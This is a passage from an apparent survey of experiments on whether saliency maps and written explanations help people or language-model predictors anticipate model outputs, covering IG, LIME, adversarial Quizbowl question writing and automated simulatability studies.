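| Type of map | Correct judgements out of 120 |
|---|---|
| IG | 97 |
| No map | 95 |
| Conservative LRP | 87 |
| Only the answer highlighted | 86 |

Conservative LRP is a version of layer-wise relevance propagation adapted to models like BERT. The differences are not statistically significant, even when a further group that saw highlights chosen by people is included. Each group in the table had only 15 people, so the study could have missed a moderate benefit. Still, a map cannot help in this task just by revealing the answer, and IG produced no detectable improvement over having no map. This fits the suspicion that the 2021 maps helped partly by revealing the answer, although judging an answer and predicting it are different skills.

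People also rated the IG maps less helpful than highlighting only the answer, and they took longer when using the maps. Pafla and colleagues speculate that the unhelpful maps made people check the text more carefully. Across all conditions, including several with written explanations, people recognized 95 percent of the model's correct answers as correct but only 52 percent of its wrong answers as wrong. Those who trusted the model more tended to do worse.

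## Other experiments with human readers of saliency maps

In the experiment by González and colleagues, the answer was part of the text, so a map could highlight the answer itself. Highlighting on a photograph reveals much less, because an answer such as "no" does not appear anywhere in the photograph. An earlier study of questions about photographs found no measurable benefit from maps.

### Learning a model from its answers

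Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues (2018), in *Do explanations make VQA models more predictable to a human?*, used a model that answers questions about images by choosing from 1,000 possible answers. Crowdworkers guessed whether the model would answer correctly in one task and guessed its exact answer in the other. Each of the 280 workers saw a single question, such as "Is it raining?", with 100 photographs, 50 for practice and 50 for the test.

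After each practice guess, some workers learned what the model had done. Some also saw one of three displays: the model's confidence in its top five answers (without the answers themselves), a map of its attention, or a Grad-CAM map, which uses gradients to highlight the regions that contributed to its top answer.

| Accuracy (%) | Will the model be right? | What will it answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Always giving the most common response to the question | 58.3 | 31.4 |
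| People without feedback | 62.7 | 21.3 |
| People with feedback | 75.8 | 51.1 |

People learned the model's tendencies from feedback. For instance, when asked whether it was raining, the model often answered "no" whatever the photograph showed. None of the three displays changed accuracy significantly, with or without feedback. The workers were divided among more than ten conditions, so the study could have missed a small benefit from the displays, but it clearly detected the benefit of feedback.

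The maps did contain information about the model's failures. A small neural network given the question and ordinary image features predicted with 65 percent accuracy whether the model would answer correctly. Its accuracy was 73.1 percent when Grad-CAM maps replaced the image features. But people who received feedback already did slightly better than that, so the maps may have had little to add. Chandrasekaran and colleagues also noticed, while trying the tasks themselves, how easy it was to imagine patterns in the maps.

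### Withholding the explanation

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, designed their tests so that an explanation could not give away the output. They recruited 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. The students predicted the outputs of models that classified sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, and of models that used personal records to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000. None of the explanations came from gradients, but the same design would work for a gradient map.

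The forward test had four stages.

1. The student studies 16 examples with the model's outputs but no explanations.
2. The student predicts the model's outputs for 16 or 32 new inputs.
3. The student studies the original 16 examples again, now with explanations.
4. The student predicts the outputs for the same new inputs again, without seeing any explanations or the 16 examples.

In the counterfactual test, the student saw an input, the model's output and a slightly changed version of the input, then predicted the model's output for the changed version. The student then repeated the predictions while seeing an explanation of the original output.

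Hase and Bansal also balanced the inputs so that the model was wrong on half of them. Someone who always guessed the correct label in the forward test would therefore score only 50 percent, which limits how much belief bias can help people.

| Change in accuracy (percentage points) | Forward | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|
| LIME (weights for five words or features) | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchor (a rule that almost guarantees the output) | +0.9 | +5.7 |
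| Prototype (a similar known example, with its important words) | −2.6 | +9.5 |
| Decision boundary (small edits that flip the output) | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| All four combined | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Only the gain of 9.5 points was statistically significant. When Hase and Bansal grouped the results by type of data instead, LIME improved accuracy by 11.3 points on the income records, but no method had a significant effect on film reviews. Two of the twenty comparisons were therefore significant, when chance alone would produce about one. The margins of error were 8 to 13 points, so the experiment cannot rule out useful effects for the other methods. The prototype method cannot explain an existing model, because it is a separate model that people have to use instead.

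One successful counterfactual prediction involved the review "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two." The changed version replaced "sucks" with "bothers", among other edits, but kept "funny" and "moment", the words to which LIME had given most of the positive weight. The model's output stayed positive. With LIME or the prototype explanation, five of six predictions were correct, up from three of six.

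LIME was less informative about a review that called a film "bittersweet" and "rich with human events". Changing three words (for example, "bittersweet" to "teary") made the model's output negative. LIME had listed all three words but given each a weight below 0.04, so nothing in the explanation suggested that changing them would matter.

Some students said they found it hard to remember what they had learned in the forward test. This supports González and colleagues' objection that withholding explanations makes the task too hard to learn. However, Chandrasekaran and colleagues' workers learned a great deal from 50 examples, although their task was narrower because the question never changed.

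González and colleagues also point out that the students always made predictions without explanations before making them with explanations. Practice could therefore have raised the second score, and tiredness could have lowered it.

The counterfactual test avoids most of this dispute. The explanation stays on screen, so people don't have to remember it, and it is for a different input, so it can't simply show them the answer. All five methods had positive changes in this test, compared with two in the forward test. Hase and Bansal suggest that explanations may help only when people can see them beside the input, though the margins of error are too wide to confirm this.

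The students also rated how well each explanation showed the reasons for the model's output. There was no detectable link between higher ratings and better predictions. On film reviews, a rating of 5 rather than 4 on a seven-point scale was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points. Complaints about a map, such as those about IG in the 2021 experiment, are therefore poor evidence that it is less useful for prediction.

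### Writing questions that defeat a model

A person who understands a model's weaknesses should be able to write questions that it gets wrong. In *Trick Me If You Can*, Wallace, Rodriguez and colleagues (2018) asked trivia enthusiasts to do this for Quizbowl, a competition in which a moderator reads out a paragraph of clues, from hardest to easiest, and players interrupt as soon as they know the answer. The enthusiasts tried to write questions that people could answer but that a model would get wrong, or get right only near the end.

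As 115 writers typed their questions, the screen showed the model's top five guesses, the point at which it first found the right answer, and the question with its important words highlighted. They wrote 807 questions against a search system, whose highlights marked words that matched its stored text, and 406 against a neural network, whose highlights came from multiplying the gradient by each word's embedding.

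The new questions were harder for models but no harder for people. The accuracy of another neural model, which nobody had targeted, fell from 54.1 to 32.4 percent on the first-round questions written against the search system. In a trial with 60 of the new questions and 60 ordinary ones, human players answered 89.7 percent of the new ones correctly and 84.2 percent of the ordinary ones. A stronger system that had once beaten a team of experts by 475 points to 200 on ordinary questions lost to a comparable team by 300 to 30 on the new ones.

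But a writer could cause a failure without foreseeing it. In one example, the model identified the composer Johannes Brahms from a sentence that named Karl Ferdinand Pohl. The writer replaced Pohl's name with a description of his job, and the model guessed Chopin. When the model later identified Brahms from the title "Variations on a Theme by Haydn", the writer translated the title into German. The screen showed at once whether each change had worked, so someone with no idea how the model worked could have succeeded by trial and error.

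Wallace and colleagues did not include a group of writers who had live guesses but no highlights, so their results cannot separate the effect of the highlights from that of the guesses. The individual cases give mixed evidence on whether the highlights helped. One writer removed the highlighted words "ellipse" and "parabola" from a question about conic sections, and the search system switched its answer to "sphere". Another writer kept changing the words highlighted for the neural network, never misled it, and gave up. In interviews, several writers said the interface was most useful for identifying overused clues, but the model's guesses alone could have revealed many of these.

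People who do mislead a model may still be partly wrong about why they succeeded. *To what extent do human explanations of model behavior align* (Prasad, Nie and colleagues, 2020) used sentence pairs that annotators had written to mislead a model. The annotators also explained why their label was right and why the model might have failed. For 60 pairs, three of the researchers marked the words that were important according to each explanation, then compared them with the sizes of the IG scores.

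They subtracted the correlation they got from explanations of unrelated pairs. The remaining correlation averaged 0.34 for three smaller models and 0.23 for their larger versions, so people's accounts overlapped with the attributions, but not closely. This is only indirect evidence about the annotators' understanding, because they were not describing these models, and the comparison is valid only if IG is faithful.

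### Live feedback with and without highlights

In *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021) ran the comparison missing from the Quizbowl study, but on a different task. Their BERT model classified hotel reviews as genuine or fake with 89.8 percent accuracy. People classify such reviews correctly only about 60 percent of the time, so they have few reliable beliefs of their own to use.

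The 173 crowdworkers, about 25 per group, first guessed the model's label for a review. They then had three minutes to edit the review so that the label changed, without altering the experience it described. Everyone saw the model's label and confidence update as they typed. Some groups also saw highlights during the 20 training reviews. People got a test review without highlights after every two training reviews, so they only briefly had to remember what they had learned.

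| Group (%) | Correct guesses of the label | Labels changed in training | Labels changed in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| No highlights | 57.1 | 15.0 | 12.4 |
| LIME | 56.4 | 14.4 | 7.7 |
| IG | 56.6 | 23.6 | 13.6 |
| Word weights from a simpler model | 60.5 | 32.2 | 21.3 |
| The same weights and a list of cue words | 55.7 | 40.6 | 31.6 |

IG highlights raised the share of changed labels from 15.0 to 23.6 percent, a significant improvement over live feedback alone. The benefit almost disappeared once the highlights were gone. People had used the IG map to choose which words to edit, but had learned little from it about the next review.

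The simpler model in the table gives each word a fixed weight, and Arora and colleagues trained it to imitate BERT on about 13,700 other hotel reviews. The cue words were the 20 words that this simpler model associated most strongly with each label. People who trained with this list changed more than twice as many labels in the test as people who trained without explanations.

This complicates the objection to withholding explanations. People could learn something useful and apply it later, as long as the lesson was about the model in general. An IG map explains one output, so a reader has to work out the general pattern from many maps.

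No explanation significantly improved people's guesses of the label, even though their edits let them see the model's output for about 225 texts. But they always guessed before any highlights appeared, so the experiment does not test whether a visible map helps with forward prediction. The experiment also suggests that finding a weakness is easier than predicting an output. A person can change a label by knowing a few words that influence the model, but has to know how all the words combine to predict it.

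### Which words tell a reader the category

The choice of attribution method can matter as much as whether people see highlights at all. Lu and colleagues asked crowdworkers to name a text's category from its highest-scoring words. IG did best, but three of the seven methods did not significantly beat random words on both datasets.

| Score (%) | Film reviews | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| Random words | 42.9 | 64.1 |
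| Gradient times embedding | 52.1 | 71.5 |
| DeepLIFT | 53.5 | 68.1 |
| LIME | 39.0 | 62.9 |

The Quizbowl highlights for the neural network also used gradient times embedding. The plain gradient scored 79.5 on the same film reviews, so how the gradient was reduced to one number per word greatly affected what people could learn from the saliency map.

LIME's low scores are surprising because it had the best comprehensiveness and sufficiency of the methods compared in earlier results on film reviews, which Lu and colleagues cite. It may have found words that influenced the model but meant little to a person. Or the importance scores it gave to words may have been noisy, since LIME estimates them from a sample of altered texts and Lu and colleagues used a software library's default settings. Their test cannot distinguish these explanations, because a method does well on it by picking words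 that suggest the correct category to a person, whether or not the model relied on them.

Showing more words did not always help. With IG, workers identified the category of 28 of the 100 film reviews from a short list of words but failed with a longer one. Workers recognised one negative review from its top five or ten words but not from its top 20, perhaps because the longer list included "well". Some of these reversals must be noise, since different workers judged each version and random words produced 42 reversals. But the number of highlighted words can change a reader's conclusion even when the attributions stay the same.

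### How people read a coloured word

All these experiments assume that people read the highlighting as intended. *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text* tested this assumption by asking 50 crowdworkers to rate, from 1 to 7, how important a word had been to a model. Each person rated one word in each of 150 short reviews. The colours were random, so any consistent tendency to rate certain words higher had to come from the reader or the display.

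Colour had by far the largest effect on the ratings, but longer words also seemed more important, up to about eight letters, probably because they cover a larger coloured area. Words in short sentences got higher ratings than words in long ones. Strongly positive or negative words also got higher ratings, which suggests that people were partly rating how much they thought a word should matter when judging a review. One participant gave a red full stop a 3 because they could not see why it would be important.

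A second study used German sentences and a fact-checking task with 25 people. It confirmed the effects of word length and sentence length, and also found effects of word position and capitalisation that had not appeared in English. In a third study, with 60 people and real IG scores, word length still distorted the ratings, but the effect of sentiment was no longer significant. *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (2023) reproduced the effects of word length and capitalisation on Wikipedia text, the kind SQuAD uses.

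These biases could matter for adversarial passages, where the fake answer is often a capitalised name. If capital letters make a word look more important, a reader may overestimate the fake answer's influence on the model. None of these studies tested this effect, and they measured ratings instead of predictions, so they do not show how many wrong predictions the biases would cause.

The third study also tried two remedies. The first used bar charts above the words, which gave every word the same drawing area and removed the effect of word length. The second adjusted each colour to compensate for the errors that a statistical model predicted readers would make. This removed a gradual drift in ratings during the experiment, but introduced a different distortion related to word length. Most of the other biases remained under both remedies.

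### Checking the answers of newer models

In *HoT*, Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025) prompted models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro to repeat the question with its key facts highlighted, then highlight the same facts wherever they appeared in the answer. The result looks much like a saliency map, but the model generates the highlights as part of its text, and they don't measure what influenced the answer.

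In their human study, 63 students judged whether a model's answers were correct under time pressure. Highlights cut the average time per answer from 62.4 to 47.3 seconds and made people better at recognising correct answers. But when the answer was wrong, the highlights tended to make people think it was right. Pafla and colleagues had also found that people missed many of a model's mistakes, but that result combined people who saw highlights with people who did not.

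Speed and overall accuracy can therefore improve while error detection gets worse. If a model is right 90 percent of the time, a display that makes every answer look convincing will lead people to judge most answers correctly but miss nearly all the mistakes. An experiment on over-reliance has to report results separately for the model's right and wrong answers, as Nguyen and colleagues did.

Some recent work tests written explanations instead of highlights. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), for example, recruited 28 volunteers, most of whom often used language models at work. Because experiments with people are hard to run on a large scale, *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* uses a language model to make the predictions. However, *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that such a predictor can bypass the explanation.

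## Language models as stand-ins for human readers

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, and many of those described so far had only 10 to 25 people per group. A language model can make the same kind of predictions far more cheaply. In *ConSim*, Poché, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) compared explanations based on concepts, which are patterns in a model's internal values that researchers label with words. They had GPT-4o-mini predict the outputs of text classifiers in 24,560 experimental settings for about $7.

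Their predictor receives a description of the task, followed by examples of the classifier's outputs with explanations. It then predicts the classifier's outputs for new texts without explanations, as Hase and Bansal's students did.

Other studies keep the explanation in view but ask about a different input. They run the predictor in two phases, without and with the explanation, and report the difference:

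$$\Delta = \text{accuracy with the explanation} - \text{accuracy without it}.$$

### Sentences, single words and step-by-step reasoning

In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth applied this measure to Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen2.5, three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They took 1,204 pairs of questions from SQuAD 2.0, each pair about the same passage. Each model answered both questions, abstaining when it found no answer in the passage. GPT-5-mini then predicted the model's answer to the second question.

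1. In the first phase, the predictor gets the first question, the model's answer to it, and the second question.
2. In the second phase, it gets the same material and an explanation of the model's first answer.

This is counterfactual prediction, but the question changes and the passage stays the same, so the experiment does not test distractor sentences.

| Change in exact match (points) | Llama 3 | Mistral | Qwen2.5 |
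|---|---|---|---|
| Most influential sentence | +16.9 | +9.9 | +14.7 |
| Most influential word | −0.3 | −1.1 | +0.6 |
| The sentence and the word | +8.9 | +8.1 | +8.8 |
| The same evidence in fluent prose | +1.7 | +2.2 | +2.4 |
| The model's justification after answering | +3.2 | +2.8 | +4.5 |
| The model's step-by-step reasoning | +24.0 | +18.4 | +22.3 |

Each figure is a net change. For Llama, the most influential sentence corrected 265 wrong predictions and made 61 right ones wrong. The difference of 204, divided by 1,204, gives 16.9 points.

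Hong and Roth computed the attributions with a method related to SHAP, which removes parts of the passage and measures how the probability of the model's answer changes. They did not use gradients because gradient methods have no standard implementation for models that generate their answers. The sentence test could still be done with gradients, since integrated gradients (IG) scores can be summed over a sentence as easily as over a word.

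The failure of single-word explanations is weak evidence about highlighted passages. For a question about who patented a high-pressure engine in 1805, the predictor given the one-word explanation learned only that "Arthur" was important, while the sentence version quoted the full sentence about Arthur Woolf and his patent. A person with a saliency map sees the important word inside its sentence, which is closer to having both explanations.

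But the predictor did worse with both than with the sentence alone, even though it had all the same information. Rewriting the evidence as fluent prose removed most of the gain. These results suggest that the measure depends heavily on how GPT-5-mini responds to particular wording, as well as on which evidence the attribution method picked.

### How much of the gain is about the model

The predictor may also have used the explanations to answer the second question itself. Hong and Roth write in their main text that the predictor had the passage, but the prompts they publish do not contain it. One of their examples suggests that the passage was missing. Without an explanation, the predictor answered that the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded in 1890. The passage mentions only an Office of Western Medicine, founded in 1263, so a predictor that had the passage would be unlikely to answer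 1890.

When the predictor was not given the passage, quoting any sentence from it would help by supplying some of the missing text. For Llama, a randomly chosen sentence raised exact match by 4.5 points. The most influential sentence raised it by 12.4 points more than the random one did, which is the best evidence that the attributions carried information.

Even this comparison may favour the sentence that supports the first answer over a random sentence. The unanswerable questions in SQuAD 2.0 imitate answerable ones, so two questions about a passage often concern the same fact, and the sentence that supports one answer may also contain the other. Including the whole passage in both phases would remove this advantage.

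The sentence result also depended on the predictor. When DeepSeek-R1 replaced GPT-5-mini, the gain for Llama fell from 16.9 to 3.9 points. When shown the sentence, the two predictors gave exactly the same answer for only 29 percent of the pairs. Step-by-step reasoning still produced a gain of 17.9 points with DeepSeek-R1.

Step-by-step reasoning, like a quoted sentence, can help the predictor because it often contains facts from the passage. To check this, Hong and Roth gave the predictor one model's reasoning and asked it to predict another model's answers. Llama's reasoning raised exact match by 24.0 points when the predictor was predicting Llama and by an average of 18.2 points when it was predicting the other two models. Much of the gain therefore came from help with the question rather than from information about Llama.

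That comparison probably overstates how much of the benefit was specific to Llama, because the reasoning helped less in predicting Mistral's answers, whichever model wrote it. A fairer comparison keeps the predicted model fixed and changes the source of the reasoning.

| Gain in exact match (points) | With its own reasoning | With another model's reasoning (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting Llama 3 | 24.0 | 20.9 |
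| Predicting Mistral | 18.4 | 16.9 |
| Predicting Qwen2.5 | 22.3 | 21.0 |

A model's own reasoning helped the predictor by only 1.3 to 3.1 points more than another model's reasoning did. So most of the advantage of step-by-step reasoning in this experiment did not depend on the predictor learning anything about the particular model.

In another test, Hong and Roth trained a smaller student model to imitate each of the three models. One version of the student learned only from the larger model's answers, and the other learned from its explanations as well. Both then answered new questions, given the passage but no explanation.

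Training on the most influential sentences changed the student's exact match by −1.0 to +0.2 points, so the benefit of attributions disappeared. Training on step-by-step reasoning still raised it by 15.3 points for Llama and 3.3 for Mistral. The student always had the passage, so a quoted sentence gave it no new text, which fits the suspicion about the first test. But the student also had to learn from the explanations during training, which is harder than reading one beside the question.

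### Predictors that solve the task themselves

A predictor can also ignore the explanation. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché and colleagues repeated the *ConSim* experiments on six text classification datasets and added attributions and written explanations. Like Hase and Bansal, they chose texts so that the classifier was wrong on half of them. A predictor that always gave the correct label would therefore score only 50 percent.

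On IMDB film reviews, four language models given only the class names chose the correct label more than 90 percent of the time. They matched the classifier's prediction on 45 to 53 percent of reviews, and explanations did not raise the match rate above that range. Across all the datasets, predictions from different kinds of prompt, with or without explanations, agreed with each other 77 to 90 percent of the time.

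For three of the four predictors, concept explanations typically added one to three points. LIME attributions significantly improved only one predictor, Qwen-3.5-9B, and made Llama-3.1-8B significantly worse. The clearest gains came on an emotion dataset with easily confused labels, such as anger and annoyance, where the predictors could not simply work out the right label.

This shortcut closely resembles the belief bias of people who had no saliency map in the 2021 experiment. Qwen's predictions generally got worse when the researchers instructed it to reproduce the classifier's output even where Qwen disagreed with it.

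A person with belief bias predicts that the classifier will give the correct answer, while a language model predicts the answer it would give itself, which may be wrong in the same way as the classifier's. On several datasets, predictors given only the class names matched the classifier more than 70 percent of the time. Even if these matches included every correct output, they must also have included at least 40 percent of the errors. So a machine predictor can predict some failures without any explanation, because it would fail on the same texts.

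*ConSim* tried to block the shortcut by replacing class names with labels, such as "Class_0" for "surgeon", so that the predictor had to learn what each class means from the examples and explanations. The later study exposed a problem with this remedy by adding a deliberately useless explanation that only names the predicted class. When the class names are hidden, this explanation reveals that "Class_0" means "surgeon".

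When the class names were hidden, the useless explanation beat every real concept method and raised accuracy by 13.8 points over no explanation. When the names were visible, it changed accuracy by only 0.2 points. An explanation can therefore score well when the names are hidden by revealing them, much as a saliency map can score well in forward prediction by highlighting the answer.

These predictors had at most 15 billion parameters and did not reason before answering, so larger models may follow explanations better. The researchers recommend including even more of the classifier's errors, using several predictors, and choosing tasks that a predictor cannot easily solve alone. Passages with distractor sentences would meet the last condition only if the distractors also misled the predictor or something else kept it from answering correctly.

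### Gradient attributions as lists of words

Two of these automated studies included gradient attributions, and neither found a benefit specific to them. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* compared ten attribution methods, including gradient saliency and IG, with Qwen-3.5-9B as the predictor. LIME ranked first, but its average lead over the other methods was at most 0.4 points, and no two methods differed significantly.

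*ALMANACS* (Mills, Su and colleagues, 2023) tested IG on two open language models, using yes/no questions about topics such as hiring decisions and moral dilemmas. The questions had no objectively correct answer, so a predictor could not succeed just by knowing the right answer. GPT-4 read ten similar questions, each with the tested model's probability of answering "yes", then predicted that probability for a new question. In the IG condition, each example came with a list of its 25 highest-scoring tokens.

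The Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero for a perfect prediction, measured the gap between the predicted and actual probabilities. For one model, the average divergence was 0.10 with or without integrated gradients (IG). For the other, it was 0.09 with IG and 0.08 without.

GPT-4 could use a good explanation. Mills and colleagues built an artificial model from a simple formula and described it to GPT-4. A vague description reduced the divergence from 0.54 to 0.30, and the exact weights reduced it to 0.16. The IG lists were much less informative. They ranked tokens by the size of their scores, ignoring sign, so a word that pushed the model towards "no" could look the same as one that pushed it towards "yes".

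### People and machines with the same explanations

Few studies have given people and language models the same prediction task. Mills and colleagues hired ten people for 40 hours each and collected predictions on 1,848 prompts. On average across five topics, no type of explanation clearly helped either the people or GPT-4. This is only weak evidence that language models can stand in for people, because two insensitive tests would also both show no effect. On hiring decisions, written explanations and highlighted words helped people but not GPT-4. GPT-4 also predicted better than people in almost every setting, so it had less room to improve.

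Hong and Roth made a more direct comparison in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, using yes/no questions that require background knowledge, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop. The predictor saw a model's answer to one question and guessed its answer to a related one, first without the model's explanation and then with it.

Both people and language models did better with explanations, but the language models improved much more. GPT-3.5 Turbo gained about 31 points on average and GPT-4.1 about 15. The 28 volunteers, who predicted GPT-4's answers, improved their accuracy from 61.4 to 63.4 percent. That is about 14 more correct predictions out of 700, which could easily be chance. Practice may also have contributed, because the volunteers always worked without explanations first.

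Part of the difference comes from the scoring. People had to choose "yes" or "no", but the language models could decline to guess, and a refusal counted as wrong. In one set of questions, step-by-step explanations raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 66.0 to 80.9 percent. The explanations mainly made the model answer more often. Its share of attempted questions rose from 76.8 to 91.9 percent, while its accuracy on those it attempted rose only from 86.0 to 88.1 percent. Replacing every refusal with a coin toss would have cut the gain from 15 points to about 7.

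The volunteers' average confidence also rose, from 3.2 to 4.4 on a five-point scale, although their accuracy barely changed. Some switched from a right prediction to a wrong one because of a convincing detail that had no bearing on the model's next answer.

On the questions that both had answered, GPT-3.5 Turbo's predictions matched people's about 60 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected from random guessing on yes/no questions. GPT-4.1 was the stronger predictor, but its predictions matched people's only 57 percent of the time, so it was no better a substitute for a person.

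Poché and colleagues cite earlier work in which language models and people tended to favour the same explanations, but they regard the models as a way to decide which human studies are worth running. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) argues that language models cannot replace human participants in situations too far from the models' training data.

People tend to overrate long words in a saliency map because they misjudge the colours. A language model that receives the words as a plain list has no colours to misjudge, so it lacks this source of error. It could correctly rank two displays by how well it reads them itself and still be wrong about which one a person would read better.

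### Combining kinds of explanation

If highlighted words are accurate but hard to use, and written explanations are easy to read but often unfaithful, one option is to base the explanations on the highlights. Sun's doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), describes two such methods. One feeds highlights into the model as it learns to write explanations. The other, for fact-checking, finds pairs of phrases in the claim and the evidence that influenced the model, then has the model explain how the phrases agree or conflict and why it is uncertain.

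Sun and her collaborators tested the second method by inserting words into the input and checking whether the explanations mentioned the words that changed the model's uncertainty. The method did better on this test than ordinary prompting, and people generally preferred its explanations. The version that forced the model's attention onto the selected phrases was more faithful, but the version that only listed them in the prompt seemed more helpful to readers. Nobody had to predict the model's answers, so it is unknown whether either version would help with that.

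The quality of the highlights also limits what the writing can explain. Sun reports that, in the study that found highlights biased by position, gradient-based methods were also poor at showing which part of the supplied text a model had used for its answer. A reader needs to know something close to this when the text contains a distractor sentence. A new method based on selected attention heads did better in most cases.

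In a user study from the same thesis, participants decided whether to accept a model's verdict on a factual claim. They could open two evidence passages, and some also saw a written explanation of the verdict or of the model's uncertainty. People did not find one kind of explanation significantly more useful than the other. They relied mainly on the evidence, and 64 percent of them opened both passages for every claim.
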